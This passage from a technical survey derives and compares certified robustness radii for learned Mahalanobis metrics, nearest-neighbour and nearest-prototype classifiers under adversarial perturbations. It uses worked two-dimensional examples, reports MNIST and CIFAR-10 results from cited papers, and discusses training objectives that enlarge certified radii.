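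LMNN can increase the distance margin while reducing the radius, because its loss penalises small distance margins and long distances between same-class neighbours but has no term for the radius. Yang and colleagues show this on an artificial dataset with two coordinates. One class fills a rectangle. Most of the other class lies half a unit below it, and the rest forms a small cluster touching its right edge. LMNN stretched both directions and gave the larger weight to the horizontal one, where the gap between the classes is smallest. This increases the distance margin, but a tiny horizontal perturbation can then change the nearest neighbour.

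Tests with random noise are unlikely to reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues trained LMNN on 2,000 MNIST digits and found an average radius of 0.153. Noise with an average length of 0.294, nearly twice that radius, lowered the accuracy of a three-neighbour vote only from 90.6% to 88.4%. In more than a hundred dimensions, a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to M(n − p), so most of its length has no effect on the triplet.

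### Looser radii for the same triplet

The exact radius needs the vector M(n − p). Three weaker certificates need less information. Two of them replace ‖M(n − p)‖ with something larger, using M = LᵀL and the fact that L stretches no vector by more than √λmax(M):

‖M(n − p)‖ ≤ √λmax(M)·‖L(n − p)‖ ≤ λmax(M)·‖n − p‖

The third ignores the cancellation. It applies the pair bound to each unsquared distance separately, and certifies a radius of

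(√d_M(x, n) − √d_M(x, p))/(2√λmax(M))

The first two columns below use the triplet from before. The last one moves n to (0, 3), directly above p.

| Certificate | M = identity, n = (1, 2) | M = diag(9, 1), n = (1, 2) | M = diag(9, 1), n = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, from ‖M(n − p)‖ | 1.414 | 0.663 | 2.000 |
| From √λmax‖L(n − p)‖ | 1.414 | 0.632 | 0.667 |
| From λmax‖n − p‖ | 1.414 | 0.471 | 0.222 |
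| Triangle inequality | 0.618 | 0.434 | 0.333 |

The chain of inequalities above guarantees the order of the first three rows. They are equal when n − p is a top eigenvector of M, as every vector is if M is a multiple of the identity. When n − p points along the least stretched direction, the λmax‖n − p‖ radius is too small by a factor of λmax/λmin, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and the √λmax‖L(n − p)‖ radius is too small by the square root of that ratio. For n = (0, 3), these factors are 9 and 3.

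To place the triangle-inequality radius, factor the distance margin as a difference of squares:

d_M(x, n) − d_M(x, p) = (√d_M(x, n) − √d_M(x, p))·(√d_M(x, n) + √d_M(x, p))

The √λmax‖L(n − p)‖ radius is therefore the triangle-inequality radius times (√d_M(x, n) + √d_M(x, p))/‖L(n − p)‖. This factor is at least 1 because the distance between Lp and Ln is at most the sum of their distances from Lx. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) proves the corresponding result for ordinary ℓp distances, that the radius from the exact boundary is at least as large as the one from the triangle inequality.

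Either of the last two rows of the table can give the larger radius. The λmax‖n − p‖ radius is larger only if √d_M(x, n) + √d_M(x, p) exceeds √λmax(M)·‖n − p‖. For n = (1, 2), the sum is 4.61 and the product is 4.24. For n = (0, 3), the sum is 4 and the product is 6, because the product scales n − p by the most that M can stretch any vector. Both radii are valid, so one can compute both and keep the larger.

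The choice of bound can decide whether a triplet counts as safe. At ε = 0.5, with M = diag(9, 1) and n = (1, 2), the exact worst-case hinge loss is max(0, 1 − 12 + 9.06) = 0. Using λmax‖n − p‖ gives a bound of 1 − 12 + 12.73 = 1.73, which is above the threshold of 1 and so cannot rule out an attack that changes the nearest point. Bounding the two distances separately gives a looser bound of 1 + 6.25 − 4.43 = 2.82.

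For a fixed linear metric, computing the exact radius takes only one multiplication by M, so there is seldom a reason to use a looser bound. The √λmax‖L(n − p)‖ form is useful when a nonlinear function f with a known Lipschitz constant replaces L, since there is then no matrix M. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses this form to certify which of two images is more similar to a reference image that an attacker has perturbed. Its f has Lipschitz constant 1 and maps every image to a unit vector, and the squared distance between two unit vectors is twice their cosine distance. The certified radius is the difference in cosine distance divided by ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖, where x₀ and x₁ are the two candidates. The generic Lipschitz certificate of Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama would divide the same difference by 2, so when the candidates' vectors are 0.2 apart, the *LipSim* radius is ten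 times larger.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form to classify images by their distance to class averages c₁ and c₂. Because of a misprint, its formula divides by 2‖c₂ − c₁‖² instead of the 2‖c₂ − c₁‖ needed for the distance to the boundary. If the averages are less than 1 apart, the printed formula gives a radius too large to be guaranteed.

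### Reference points that move

An attacker who can alter stored examples may perturb p and n instead of x. With x fixed, the two perturbations don't interact, so the worst case combines the largest distance to p with the smallest distance to n. For M = diag(9, 1), n = (1, 2) and ε = 0.5, the largest distance to p is 3.375 and the smallest distance to n is 5.87. The worst-case distance margin is therefore about 2.5, and the hinge loss is exactly 0. The spectral pair bounds would again give a loss bound of 2.82.

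When all three points move, the quadratic terms no longer cancel and no similar closed formula is available, but the triangle inequality still gives a bound. If each point has a budget of ε, each unsquared distance changes by at most 2ε√λmax(M), so the certified ε is half the triangle-inequality radius, or 0.217 in the example.

Cancellation also fails if p and n have different matrices, because δᵀ(M_p − M_n)δ remains. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026), a paper on AI agents that answer questions from databases, handles this case by applying the pair bound with a separate eigenvalue for each reference point:

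certified radius = (√d_n − √d_p)/(√λmax(M_n) + √λmax(M_p))

Here d_p and d_n are the squared distances from x to p and n, each under its own matrix. With the identity for p and diag(9, 1) for n, the certified radius is 2.606/(3 + 1) = 0.651. The true boundary is now a curve whose nearest point to x is (1, 1), at distance 1.414, so the certified radius is less than half the true safe distance.

The same paper covers a metric that changes after certification, for example through retraining. Suppose the symmetric square root of M changes by at most η in spectral norm. The unsquared distance from x to a reference point z then changes by at most

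(√λmax(M) + η)·(movement of x + movement of z) + η‖x − z‖

The last term grows with the Euclidean distance to z, so a small change in the metric matters more for distant reference points. In the example with diag(9, 1), η = 0.1 and fixed reference points, the certified radius falls from 0.434 to 0.368.

Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, lets M vary with x, so a perturbation changes both the input and the metric. Touza's theorem certifies a radius equal to the difference between the two unsquared distances divided by 2κ. Here κ is the square root of an upper bound on the eigenvalues of M, plus, if M varies, a term proportional to how fast it can change. With the settings in Touza's experiments, the square root is between about 5 and 12, but the extra term is at least 1,200, so a difference of 1 would certify a radius of less than 0.0005. The general theorem is therefore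 of little practical use at these settings, but its constants cover every metric the method could learn, and a calculation for the one it did learn might give a far larger radius.

### Low-rank metrics

If L has fewer rows than columns, M has rank below the input dimension and some perturbations change no distance. All the formulas above still hold. Voráček and Hein note that the triangle-inequality certificate does not require distinct points to have a positive distance.

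With M = diag(9, 0), only the first coordinate affects the distance, and the exact radius for n = (1, 2) is 0.5. The √λmax‖L(n − p)‖ form is also exact, as it is for every metric of rank one. The λmax‖n − p‖ form gives 0.354 because ‖n − p‖ includes the difference in the second coordinate, which has zero weight in M. Dropping a coordinate can reduce or increase robustness. The Euclidean radius is 1.414, compared with 0.5 for diag(9, 0) and 1.5 for M = diag(0, 1), which keeps only the second coordinate.

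If M(n − p) = 0, then p and n are equally far from every input, and the radius formula becomes 0/0. The certified radius should be zero, because x is already tied between the two classes. Yang and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to ‖M(n − p)‖². This can only lower the computed radius, so the certificate remains valid, but it makes the result depend on the scale of M. For example, multiplying diag(9, 1) by a millionth changes no decision but would cut the computed radius from 0.663 to 0.445.

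### Other perturbation shapes and preprocessing

Because the distance margin is linear in δ, a different budget only changes the norm in the denominator:

exact radius = (d_M(x, n) − d_M(x, p))/(2‖M(n − p)‖*)

Voráček and Hein give this formula for Euclidean nearest-prototype classifiers under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and replacing n − p with M(n − p) extends it to learned metrics. In the example, M(n − p) = (9, 1) has ℓ1 norm 10, so the ℓ∞ radius is 12/20 = 0.6. Its largest entry is 9, so the ℓ1 radius is 12/18 = 0.667. Finding the largest distance for a single pair under an ℓ∞ budget is as hard as finding the worst squared loss over a cube, but this difficulty doesn't arise for a triplet in which only x moves.

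Some features are easier to change than others. Yang and colleagues allow for this by measuring a perturbation as √(δᵀAδ), where A is a positive definite matrix that gives more weight to changes in some directions. The denominator of the radius becomes 2√((n − p)ᵀMA⁻¹M(n − p)). If a change in the first coordinate counts twice as much as an equal change in the second, then A = diag(4, 1), and the radius in the example nearly doubles, from 0.663 to 1.302 under the new measure.

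Inputs often have a limited range as well, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. Voráček and Hein show that accounting for this range can increase certified radii, because the nearest boundary point may not be a possible input. If the first coordinate in the example cannot exceed 0.5, the support point (0.659, 0.073) is not permitted. The nearest permitted boundary point is then (0.5, 1.5), and the ℓ2 radius rises from 0.663 to 1.581.

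Many systems reduce the input's dimension before they apply the metric, usually by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Write D for the matrix of this step, so that the learned distance acts on Dx. The combined metric on the original input is DᵀMD, and the exact radius is

(d_M(Dx, Dn) − d_M(Dx, Dp))/(2‖DᵀMD(n − p)‖)

The rows of a plain PCA matrix are perpendicular and have length one, so Dᵀ preserves lengths and the denominator equals 2‖M(Dn − Dp)‖. The radius computed in the reduced space is therefore also exact in the original space. Yang and colleagues used PCA to reduce MNIST from 784 dimensions to 141. Their general formula for the radius is correct, but the numerator in the printed support point for this case is wrong and should be (D(p + n)/2 − Dx)ᵀM(Dn − Dp).

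Rescaling the features changes the radius. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01, dividing by it turns a change of 0.01 in the raw input into a change of 1. A radius computed after this step overstates the protection of the raw input unless D includes the division. Scaling each input to length one is also common, but it is not linear, so no fixed D can represent it and the certificate needs a separate bound for it.

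## Certifying nearest-neighbour and prototype classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares x with every stored point, so the radius of a single triplet does not certify its decision. In a triplet (x, p, n), p has the same class as x and n has a different one. The radius can be too large, because a smaller change to x may bring another point of a different class closer than p. It can also be too small, because when n becomes closer than p, another point of p's class may still be closer than n, which leaves the decision unchanged.

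A certificate therefore has to combine many triplets. Write ρ(p, n) for the triplet radius, keeping its sign so that it is negative when n is already closer than p:

ρ(p, n) = (d_M(x, n) − d_M(x, p))/(2‖M(n − p)‖)

As an example, let M = diag(9, 1) and x = (0, 0), with same-class points p₁ = (0, 1) and p₂ = (1, 0) and rivals n₁ = (1, 2) and n₂ = (0, −2). The values of ρ are:

| Rival | ρ with p₁ | ρ with p₂ | Larger value |
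|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 0.663 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| n₂ | 0.500 | −0.271 | 0.500 |

### One neighbour

With one neighbour, an attack succeeds only if some rival n ends up at least as close to x + δ as every same-class point. For a given n, the perturbation must be at least ρ(p, n) long for each p, and therefore at least as long as the largest of these values. The attacker can choose the rival, which gives

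certified radius = min over rivals n of max over same-class points p of ρ(p, n)

In the example, the radius is min(1.000, 0.500) = 0.500. The perturbation (0, −0.5) attains it by moving x to a point equally far from n₂ and p₁. Calculating the radius from the triplet of x, p₁ and n₁ would give 0.663, which is too large.

The certificate can be loose because it considers the conditions an attack must meet one at a time. Without n₂, the certificate would be 1.000, from the pair p₂ and n₁. The shortest perturbation that makes n₁ as close as p₂ is (0, 1), but it moves x onto p₁. To make n₁ as close as both p₁ and p₂, the attacker needs (0.556, 1), which has length 1.144.

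### K neighbours

Suppose that there are two classes and that K is odd, so k = (K + 1)/2 votes are a majority. The certificate becomes

certified radius = k-th smallest over rivals n of the k-th largest over same-class points p of ρ(p, n)

If this number is negative, the certified radius is zero. To prove the bound, consider a successful attack. At least k of the K nearest points are now rivals, so at most k − 1 are same-class points. Each of these k rivals has overtaken every same-class point outside the K nearest, which is all but at most k − 1 of the same-class points. Even if these exceptions have the largest values of ρ(p, n), the rival n has overtaken a point p whose value is at least the k-th largest. Call this k-th largest value the rival's threshold. The perturbation is at least as long as the threshold of each of the k rivals. Any k rivals include one whose threshold is no lower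 than the k-th smallest among all rivals, so the perturbation is at least as long as the certificate.

For K = 3, k is 2. The second-largest values in the example are 0.663 for n₁ and −0.271 for n₂, and the second smallest of these is 0.663. The true radius is larger, at 0.878, because both rivals must overtake the same point. The certificate allows a different set of exceptions for each rival, but a real attack has one set for all of them.

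*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) derived these certificates for Euclidean distance, and Wang and colleagues extended them to Mahalanobis distances in 2020. The certificates remain valid with more than two classes, since an attack cannot succeed while the correct class has k votes. However, with more than two classes the correct class can win with fewer than k votes, and such inputs receive a certified radius of zero. This probably explains why, for K = 11 and Euclidean distance on MNIST, the certified error at a budget of zero is 3.8%, although the classifier misclassifies only 3.1% of the images.

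With N stored points, computing every ρ value takes on the order of N² steps, whatever K is. An MNIST image has roughly 6,000 same-class points and 54,000 rivals, which make 324 million pairs. Leaving out some same-class points saves time and may lower the certificate, but keeps it valid. Leaving out a rival can invalidate the certificate unless a separate bound shows that the rival is too hard to reach.

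### Exact verification for one neighbour

For one neighbour, the attacker's conditions for a given rival n are all linear in δ:

(n − p)ᵀMδ ≥ ½(d_M(x, n) − d_M(x, p)) for every same-class point p

Finding the shortest δ that satisfies them is a convex quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time. The length of the shortest such δ over all rivals is the exact radius. Each program computes the distance from x to a flat-faced region where n is closer than any same-class point. Constructing all these regions would take time exponential in the dimension, but the distance to each one is easy to compute. This is unusual, since computing the smallest harmful perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks and ensembles of decision trees.

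The cheap certificate is a special case of a more general bound. Multiply each condition by a weight λ_p ≥ 0, add them up and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Every successful δ for this rival then satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ Σ λ_p · ½(d_M(x, n) − d_M(x, p)) / ‖Σ λ_p M(n − p)‖

as long as the denominator is not zero. Putting all the weight on one point gives ρ(p, n). For n₁ in the example, weights of 1 on p₁ and 5 on p₂ raise the bound from 1.000 to 1.126, and weights of 5 and 38 give the exact value, 1.144. Choosing the best weights is the dual of the quadratic program. In a sample of MNIST programs from the 2019 paper, the best solution had on average only about 50 nonzero weights out of some 7,600. An algorithm that adjusts one weight at a time therefore works well, whereas a commercial solver needed 20 seconds for a single program with 6,000 stored points.

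The algorithm does not need to solve most of the programs. It starts with the program for the nearest rival, whose solution is a successful attack. It then skips any other rival whose easily computed lower bound exceeds the length of that attack, because that rival cannot give the minimum. In the example, n₂ comes first with a length of 0.5. The lower bound for n₁ is 1.000, so the algorithm skips its program. On MNIST, this screening reduced about 54,000 programs per image to an average of 2.5. Without first sorting the rivals by distance, about 25 programs remained.

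For Euclidean distance on 100 correctly classified MNIST images, the 2019 experiments found the following average radii:

| Method | Average ℓ2 radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate (min–max of ρ) | 1.370 | 1.0 s |
| Exact radius | 1.491 | 1.8 s |
| Attack that solves one program | 1.530 | 0.4 s |
| Attack along the line to a nearby rival | 1.851 | 1.5 s |

The certificate is on average only 8% below the exact radius, but the exact method takes less than twice as long, so there is little reason to use the certificate here. Moving x straight towards a rival is a poor attack because the nearest point of the rival's region usually lies in another direction.

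For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets, the conditions stay the same and the quadratic programs become linear programs. Wang and colleagues report a robust error of 27.1% for one-neighbour classification on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. This is far below the attack error of Wong and Kolter's ordinarily trained network at the same budget, but well above the certified error of their robustly trained network.

### The gap for eleven neighbours

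An exact method for larger K would have to consider which same-class and other-class points end up among the K nearest. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes how a K-neighbour classifier divides the input space into as many as N-choose-K regions, one for each possible set of neighbours, with up to K(N − K) faces per region. For MNIST and K = 11, N-choose-K is about 10⁴⁵. In practice, one computes the certificate, runs an attack and reports both errors.

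Wang and colleagues did this on 1,000 MNIST test images, for Euclidean distance and for a metric they had trained for robustness. They used the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified input and moves it closer to x while keeping it misclassified. The errors, in per cent, were:

| Metric and ℓ2 budget | K = 1, exact | K = 11, attack | K = 11, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust metric, 0.5 | 8.9 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
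| Robust metric, 1 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 27.6 |
| Robust metric, 2 | 75.7 | 16.0 | 76.0 |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 11.2 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Euclidean, 1 | 27.4 | 10.4 | 36.0 |
| Euclidean, 2 | 78.8 | 20.4 | 81.4 |

For K = 11, the attack error is a lower bound on the true robust error and the certified error is an upper bound. At a budget of 1, the true robust error is between 7.7% and 27.6% for the robust metric and between 10.4% and 36.0% for Euclidean distance. Both bounds are lower for the robust metric, but the ranges overlap, so they do not prove that it is better. For K = 1, the exact errors show that the robust metric is better on these images, with 22.2% against 27.4% for Euclidean distance.

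It is unclear how much of the gap is due to the certificate and how much to the attack. The Boundary Attack uses only the classifier's decisions and may miss shorter perturbations. On MNIST, the certificate seems to reflect little of any benefit from voting, since its errors for K = 11 are all slightly above the exact errors for K = 1. The 2019 experiments on telling the digit 0 from the digit 8 show the same pattern. As K rose from 1 to 9, the average certified radius fell from 2.27 to 2.18, while the average length of the best attack rose from 2.49 to 3.79. A larger k raises the certified radius by taking a later rival in the ranking and lowers it by ignoring more same-class points, and on these images the two effects roughly cancel.

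The certificate does better on some other datasets. On the satellite-image dataset Satimage, with the robust metric and a budget of 0.15, the certified error for K = 11 was 54.0%, below the exact error of 60.5% for K = 1. The true error for K = 11 is at most 54.0%, so voting provably improved robustness on those test inputs.

Theory also suggests that K matters. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves that if K is fixed, robustness falls to zero as the training set grows, wherever both labels remain possible for the same input. Robustness can approach that of the best possible classifier if K grows at least in proportion to √(dN log N). For MNIST this expression is about 23,000, so K = 11 is small by this standard, though the result does not specify the constant of proportionality.

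### Prototype classifiers and the hypothesis margin

A nearest-prototype classifier stores a small number of representative points for each class, usually learned from the training data, and assigns x to the class of the closest prototype. All the results for the one-nearest-neighbour classifier apply, with prototypes in place of training points. Having fewer points makes classification and certification faster.

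Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, certify such classifiers with the hypothesis margin:

hypothesis margin = ½(‖x − n‖ − ‖x − p‖)

Here p is the prototype closest to x, n is the closest prototype of any other class, and the distances are unsquared. The term "hypothesis margin" comes from asking how far all the prototypes could move without changing the class of x. Moving x by δ has the same effect on every distance as moving all the prototypes by −δ. A perturbation that changes the class of x must therefore be at least as long as the hypothesis margin.

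The proof works for any seminorm, a measure of length that obeys the triangle inequality but may assign zero to some nonzero vectors, as a low-rank learned metric does. Voráček and Hein show that the triangle inequality alone is enough, even for distances that do not come from a norm. Squared distances violate it. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2. In the experiments in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024), training for robustness generally gave useful certificates, but certified accuracy and accuracy under attack dropped for the models with squared distances.

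The hypothesis margin takes almost no extra computation once the classifier has found the two prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in less than 15 seconds, which is how long randomized smoothing, a method that uses many noisy copies of the input, takes for one image. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, their classifier with 128 prototypes per class had a clean error of 3.7%, an attack error of 16.4% and a certified error of 20.6%. They also use the margin to screen inputs in deployment. If an input's hypothesis margin is above ε, no attack within a budget of ε can have changed its predicted class. Rejecting all other inputs therefore stops every such attack, but at ε = 0.3 it also rejects about 20% of unaltered MNIST images.

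### Tighter and exact prototype certificates

The hypothesis margin is tight when x coincides with a prototype, but it can be far too small elsewhere. Suppose x is at 0 on a line, a same-class prototype is at 1 and a rival is at 2. The decision changes at the midpoint, 1.5, but the hypothesis margin is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Voráček and Hein use this example but misprint the margin as 1.

They prove that, for Euclidean distance, the min–max of ρ is never below the hypothesis margin. This remains true if one computes ρ only for the closest same-class prototype and takes the minimum over the rivals, which costs about as much as the hypothesis margin. For a classifier with 4,000 prototypes on MNIST, the average ℓ2 radii were:

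| Certificate | Average ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis margin | 0.39 |
| Min–max of ρ | 1.86 |
| Min–max, with pixels limited to [0, 1] | 1.96 |
| Exact radius, with pixels limited to [0, 1] | 1.99 |

The hypothesis margin is small here because most images are far from every prototype, so the closest prototype from the same class and the closest prototype from another class are at similar distances. The margin can greatly understate a classifier's robustness. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, it certified 34.4% of MNIST test images for a classifier trained by Saralajew and colleagues, while exact verification of the same classifier certified 67.1%.

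A simple test also checks whether the min–max is already exact. It uses the rival that gives the minimum and the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary between that rival and the limiting same-class prototype. If the perturbed input is at least as close to the rival as to every other same-class prototype, the perturbation is a successful attack and the bound is tight. This test was enough for about a third of the MNIST images. Across all the images, the exact method averaged fewer than two quadratic programs and about half a second per image.

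Voráček and Hein trained their own prototypes to enlarge the min–max radius. At the same budget of 1.58, their classifier had an exact robust accuracy of 73.0% and a clean accuracy of 97.3%. The best deterministic certificate for a neural network in their comparison was 62.8%. One-neighbour classification with all the training images reached 47.3%, so the learned prototypes gave higher robust accuracy even though there were fewer of them. The prototype classifier also withstood all attacks within an ℓ1 budget of 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on 85.8% of images.

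This combination is possible because Euclidean distance makes the boundary between two prototypes flat, so exact verification takes polynomial time for all three attack norms. If the classifier measures distance in ℓ∞, exact verification is NP-hard for all three, but the pairwise bounds still take little compute and can be nearly tight. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, they certified 78.7% of MNIST images for an ℓ∞ prototype classifier, and 78.9% were still classified correctly under an attack. The best networks in the comparison had certified accuracies of about 93%.

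Pixel distances work poorly for more complex images, so Voráček and Hein also tried LPIPS, a perceptual distance defined as the Euclidean distance between two images' normalised activations in a fixed neural network. On CIFAR-10, a prototype classifier using this distance had a clean accuracy of 80.3%. Against perturbations limited in LPIPS distance, its certified accuracy was 40.5% and its accuracy under attack was 70.3%. An earlier network with adversarial training had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% under attack. The certificate is valid but loose, because it allows for some activations that no image produces. It also doesn't protect against perturbations limited in pixel distance, and an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 reduced the accuracy to zero.

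### When the metric and the attack norm differ

The hypothesis margin limits the size of the perturbation as measured by the classifier's own distance. For a learned metric M = LᵀL, it limits ‖Lδ‖, while the attacker's budget usually limits ‖δ‖. Saralajew and colleagues warn that a classifier with a learned metric can have large margins and still be vulnerable to ordinary ℓp attacks. Dividing the margin by √λmax(M) gives a certified ℓ2 radius, which is the triangle-inequality radius for triplets. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves the same rule for any map with a known Lipschitz constant, including the deep networks that often compute the features.

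In the four-point example, the closest same-class point is at unsquared distance 1 and the closest rival at 2. The hypothesis margin is 0.5 in the learned distance, and dividing by √9 = 3 gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.167. The min–max of ρ gives the exact radius, 0.5, because it accounts for the direction the attacker has to move. For a linear metric, ρ (in its dual-norm form for ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budgets) is therefore a better choice than the rescaled hypothesis margin.

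### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on whether the classifier uses one neighbour or several, and then on the time available.

| Classifier | Method | Tightness | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour or prototypes | Quadratic programs with screening | Exact | 0.5 to 2 s in the MNIST experiments |
| One neighbour or prototypes | ρ with the closest same-class point only | Often good | One value of ρ per rival |
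| Prototypes with a non-Euclidean distance | Hypothesis margin | Often loose | One subtraction |
| K neighbours, large dataset | k-th smallest of k-th largest ρ | Loose for large K on MNIST | On the order of N² |
| K = 3, very small dataset | All combinations of quadratic programs | Exact | Grows exponentially with K |

Enumeration soon becomes impractical. With K = 3 and 100 points in each of two classes, there are 4,950 pairs of rivals and 100 possible exceptions, giving 495,000 programs before screening. Abstract interpretation is another possible approach. It tracks a set containing every outcome an attacker could cause. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (2026) cites a 2024 verifier of this kind for K-nearest-neighbour classifiers, by Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella.

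K = 1 is worth trying if a proof of robustness matters more than the benefits of voting. On MNIST with the robust metric, K = 1 had a lower clean error than K = 11 (2.4% compared with 3.2%) and a lower certified error. The Satimage result is a reason to compare both on the data at hand. Learned prototypes are also useful for large training sets because they reduce the number of pairs. On MNIST, they gave better exact robustness than keeping every image.

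## Training a matrix or metric for a larger certified radius

For a linear classifier or a learned metric, every certified radius in the input space is a margin divided by a norm of the learned weights. Multiplying W (along with any bias) or M by a constant changes the margin and the norm by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. For M = diag(9, 1) and the triplet x = (0, 0), p = (0, 1), n = (1, 2), multiplying M by 0.01 lowers λmax from 9 to 0.09 and the distance margin from 12 to 0.12, but the radius is still 0.663. To enlarge the radius, training has to change the relative sizes of the entries so that the margin grows relative to the norm, rather than only shrink the spectral norm. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) bases its training objective for image classifiers on this quotient, which it calls the margin-to-sensitivity ratio.

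Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, make the same objection for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. Penalising the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices limits how far an attack can move the outputs of a linearised network, but shrinking the weights reduces the attack's effect and the gaps between class scores equally. They instead penalise the change in the network's output under the worst perturbation for the linearised network, taken with both signs. On the Cora citation network, this raised accuracy under the team's own attack from 16.0% to 41.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy by half a percentage point.

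Their argument rules out using a spectral penalty on its own, but not adding one to a loss that depends on scale. The output-change penalty also falls to zero as the weights shrink to zero. In both cases the cross-entropy loss prevents this collapse, because it falls as the margins grow. When the penalty keeps the norm small, the optimiser can lower the cross-entropy only by finding weights with larger margins relative to their norm.

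### A fixed margin or a ratio

The hinge loss sets the scale through its required margin of 1. If M becomes sM, the worst-case triplet loss is

max(0, 1 − s·(d_M(x, n) − d_M(x, p) − 2ε‖M(n − p)‖))

The bracket is positive exactly when the triplet's radius exceeds ε, and a large enough s then makes the loss zero. In the example with ε = 0.5, the bracket is 2.94, so the loss is zero for s of at least 0.34. With ε = 0.7, the bracket is −0.68, so any increase in s raises the loss. The optimiser must then change the shape of M or shrink it to zero, where the loss is 1. If no metric reaches the chosen ε on enough triplets, training may well return the zero matrix, much as one-output regression returns w = 0 at large budgets.

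If the distance margin is at least 1, the radius is at least 1/(2λmax(M)·‖n − p‖), so lowering the spectral norm λmax(M) raises the guaranteed radius. Minimising other norms works similarly but gives different metrics. The table shows the diagonal metric diag(a, b) that minimises each quantity for the example triplet while keeping the distance margin at least 1, which here requires a + 3b ≥ 1.

| Quantity minimised | Resulting M | Radius |
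|---|---|---|
| λmax(M) | diag(0.25, 0.25) | 1.414 |
| Log-determinant divergence from the identity | diag(1, 1) | 1.414 |
| Trace | diag(0, 0.333) | 1.500 |
| Frobenius norm | diag(0.1, 0.3) | 1.581 |
| ‖M(n − p)‖ | diag(0.1, 0.3) | 1.581 |

All of these radii are more than twice the 0.663 that diag(9, 1) gives. Minimising ‖M(n − p)‖ always gives the largest possible radius for a single triplet. Minimising the Frobenius norm gives the same radius here only because the two entries of n − p are equal.

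The alternative is to train on the radius itself, a ratio that doesn't change when M is rescaled. Its gradient is therefore perpendicular to M. At M = diag(9, 1), for example, the derivatives of the radius with respect to the two weights are −0.0175 and 0.158, and 9 × (−0.0175) + 1 × 0.158 is zero up to rounding. Each plain gradient step therefore makes M slightly larger, which gradually slows training. Occasionally dividing M by its trace corrects this without changing any decision.

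Touza trains a metric that varies with x, using a hinge loss on the relative margin (d_miss − d_hit)/(d_miss + d_hit), where d_hit and d_miss are the unsquared learned distances to the nearest same-class and other-class points. The loss is zero once the relative margin reaches 0.2. Rescaling the metric does not change the relative margin, but a larger relative margin does not guarantee a larger certified radius. For the example triplet, switching from Euclidean distance to diag(9, 1) raises the relative margin from 0.382 to 0.566 but lowers the radius from 1.414 to 0.663. The relative margin compares distances after the metric has stretched them, so it does not measure how far the attacker has to move x.

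For a metric that does not vary with x, the triangle inequality links the two:

radius ≥ ½ · relative margin · √(λmin(M)/λmax(M)) · ‖n − p‖

A relative margin thus guarantees a useful radius only if the eigenvalues are not too unequal. Touza limits them by construction, but only loosely. With the settings in the experiments, the smallest eigenvalue can be about 0.06 while the largest is above 24, so the square root of their ratio can be 0.05 or less. Touza found that a single diagonal metric trained on the same objective was preferable to the varying one when the test inputs contained random noise.

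### Four ways to include a bound

The most direct way to train for a larger certified radius is to put ε times the norm inside the loss, as in the triplet hinge above. This gives the exact worst-case loss for each triplet, which is zero once the radius is large enough. The loss is also convex in M, because the distance margin is linear in M and a norm is convex. The set of positive semidefinite matrices is convex too, so any local minimum is global. The same holds for the exact multiclass hinge loss with ε‖w_y − w_j‖ inside it, and for linear models with one output. Neither of the metric-learning methods described below uses this objective, and their own objectives don't guarantee that a local minimum is global.

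A separate penalty adds β·λmax(M) or β·σmax(W) to the ordinary loss. The earlier bounds suggest values for β. The average worst-case triplet loss is at most the average ordinary loss plus 2ελmax(M) times the average of ‖n − p‖, so setting β to 2ε times the average of ‖n − p‖ makes the penalised loss a certified bound. For a linear classifier with multiclass hinge loss, the corresponding β is √2·ε. These values are conservative. In the example with ε = 0.5, the penalised loss is 12.73, while the exact worst-case loss is 0. The penalty still applies to triplets that are already safe, and it penalises the largest stretch even if no triplet is vulnerable in that direction.

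Luo and colleagues describe a common version for deep networks, due to Yoshida and Miyato, in which the penalty is half the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms. Squaring makes the size of the penalty's gradient for each layer proportional to that layer's σmax, so the gradient shrinks as the norm falls.

A hard cap limits λmax(M) or σmax(W) throughout training. After each step, the training algorithm computes the eigenvalues of M or the singular values of W and lowers any above the cap to the cap. This gives the closest permitted matrix in Frobenius norm. For diag(9, 1), a cap of 3 gives diag(3, 1) and raises the radius to 0.949. A cap of 1 gives Euclidean distance and a radius of 1.414. A cap can also reduce the radius. For the same triplet, the metric diag(1, 9) has a radius of 1.546, and a cap of 1 lowers it to 1.414.

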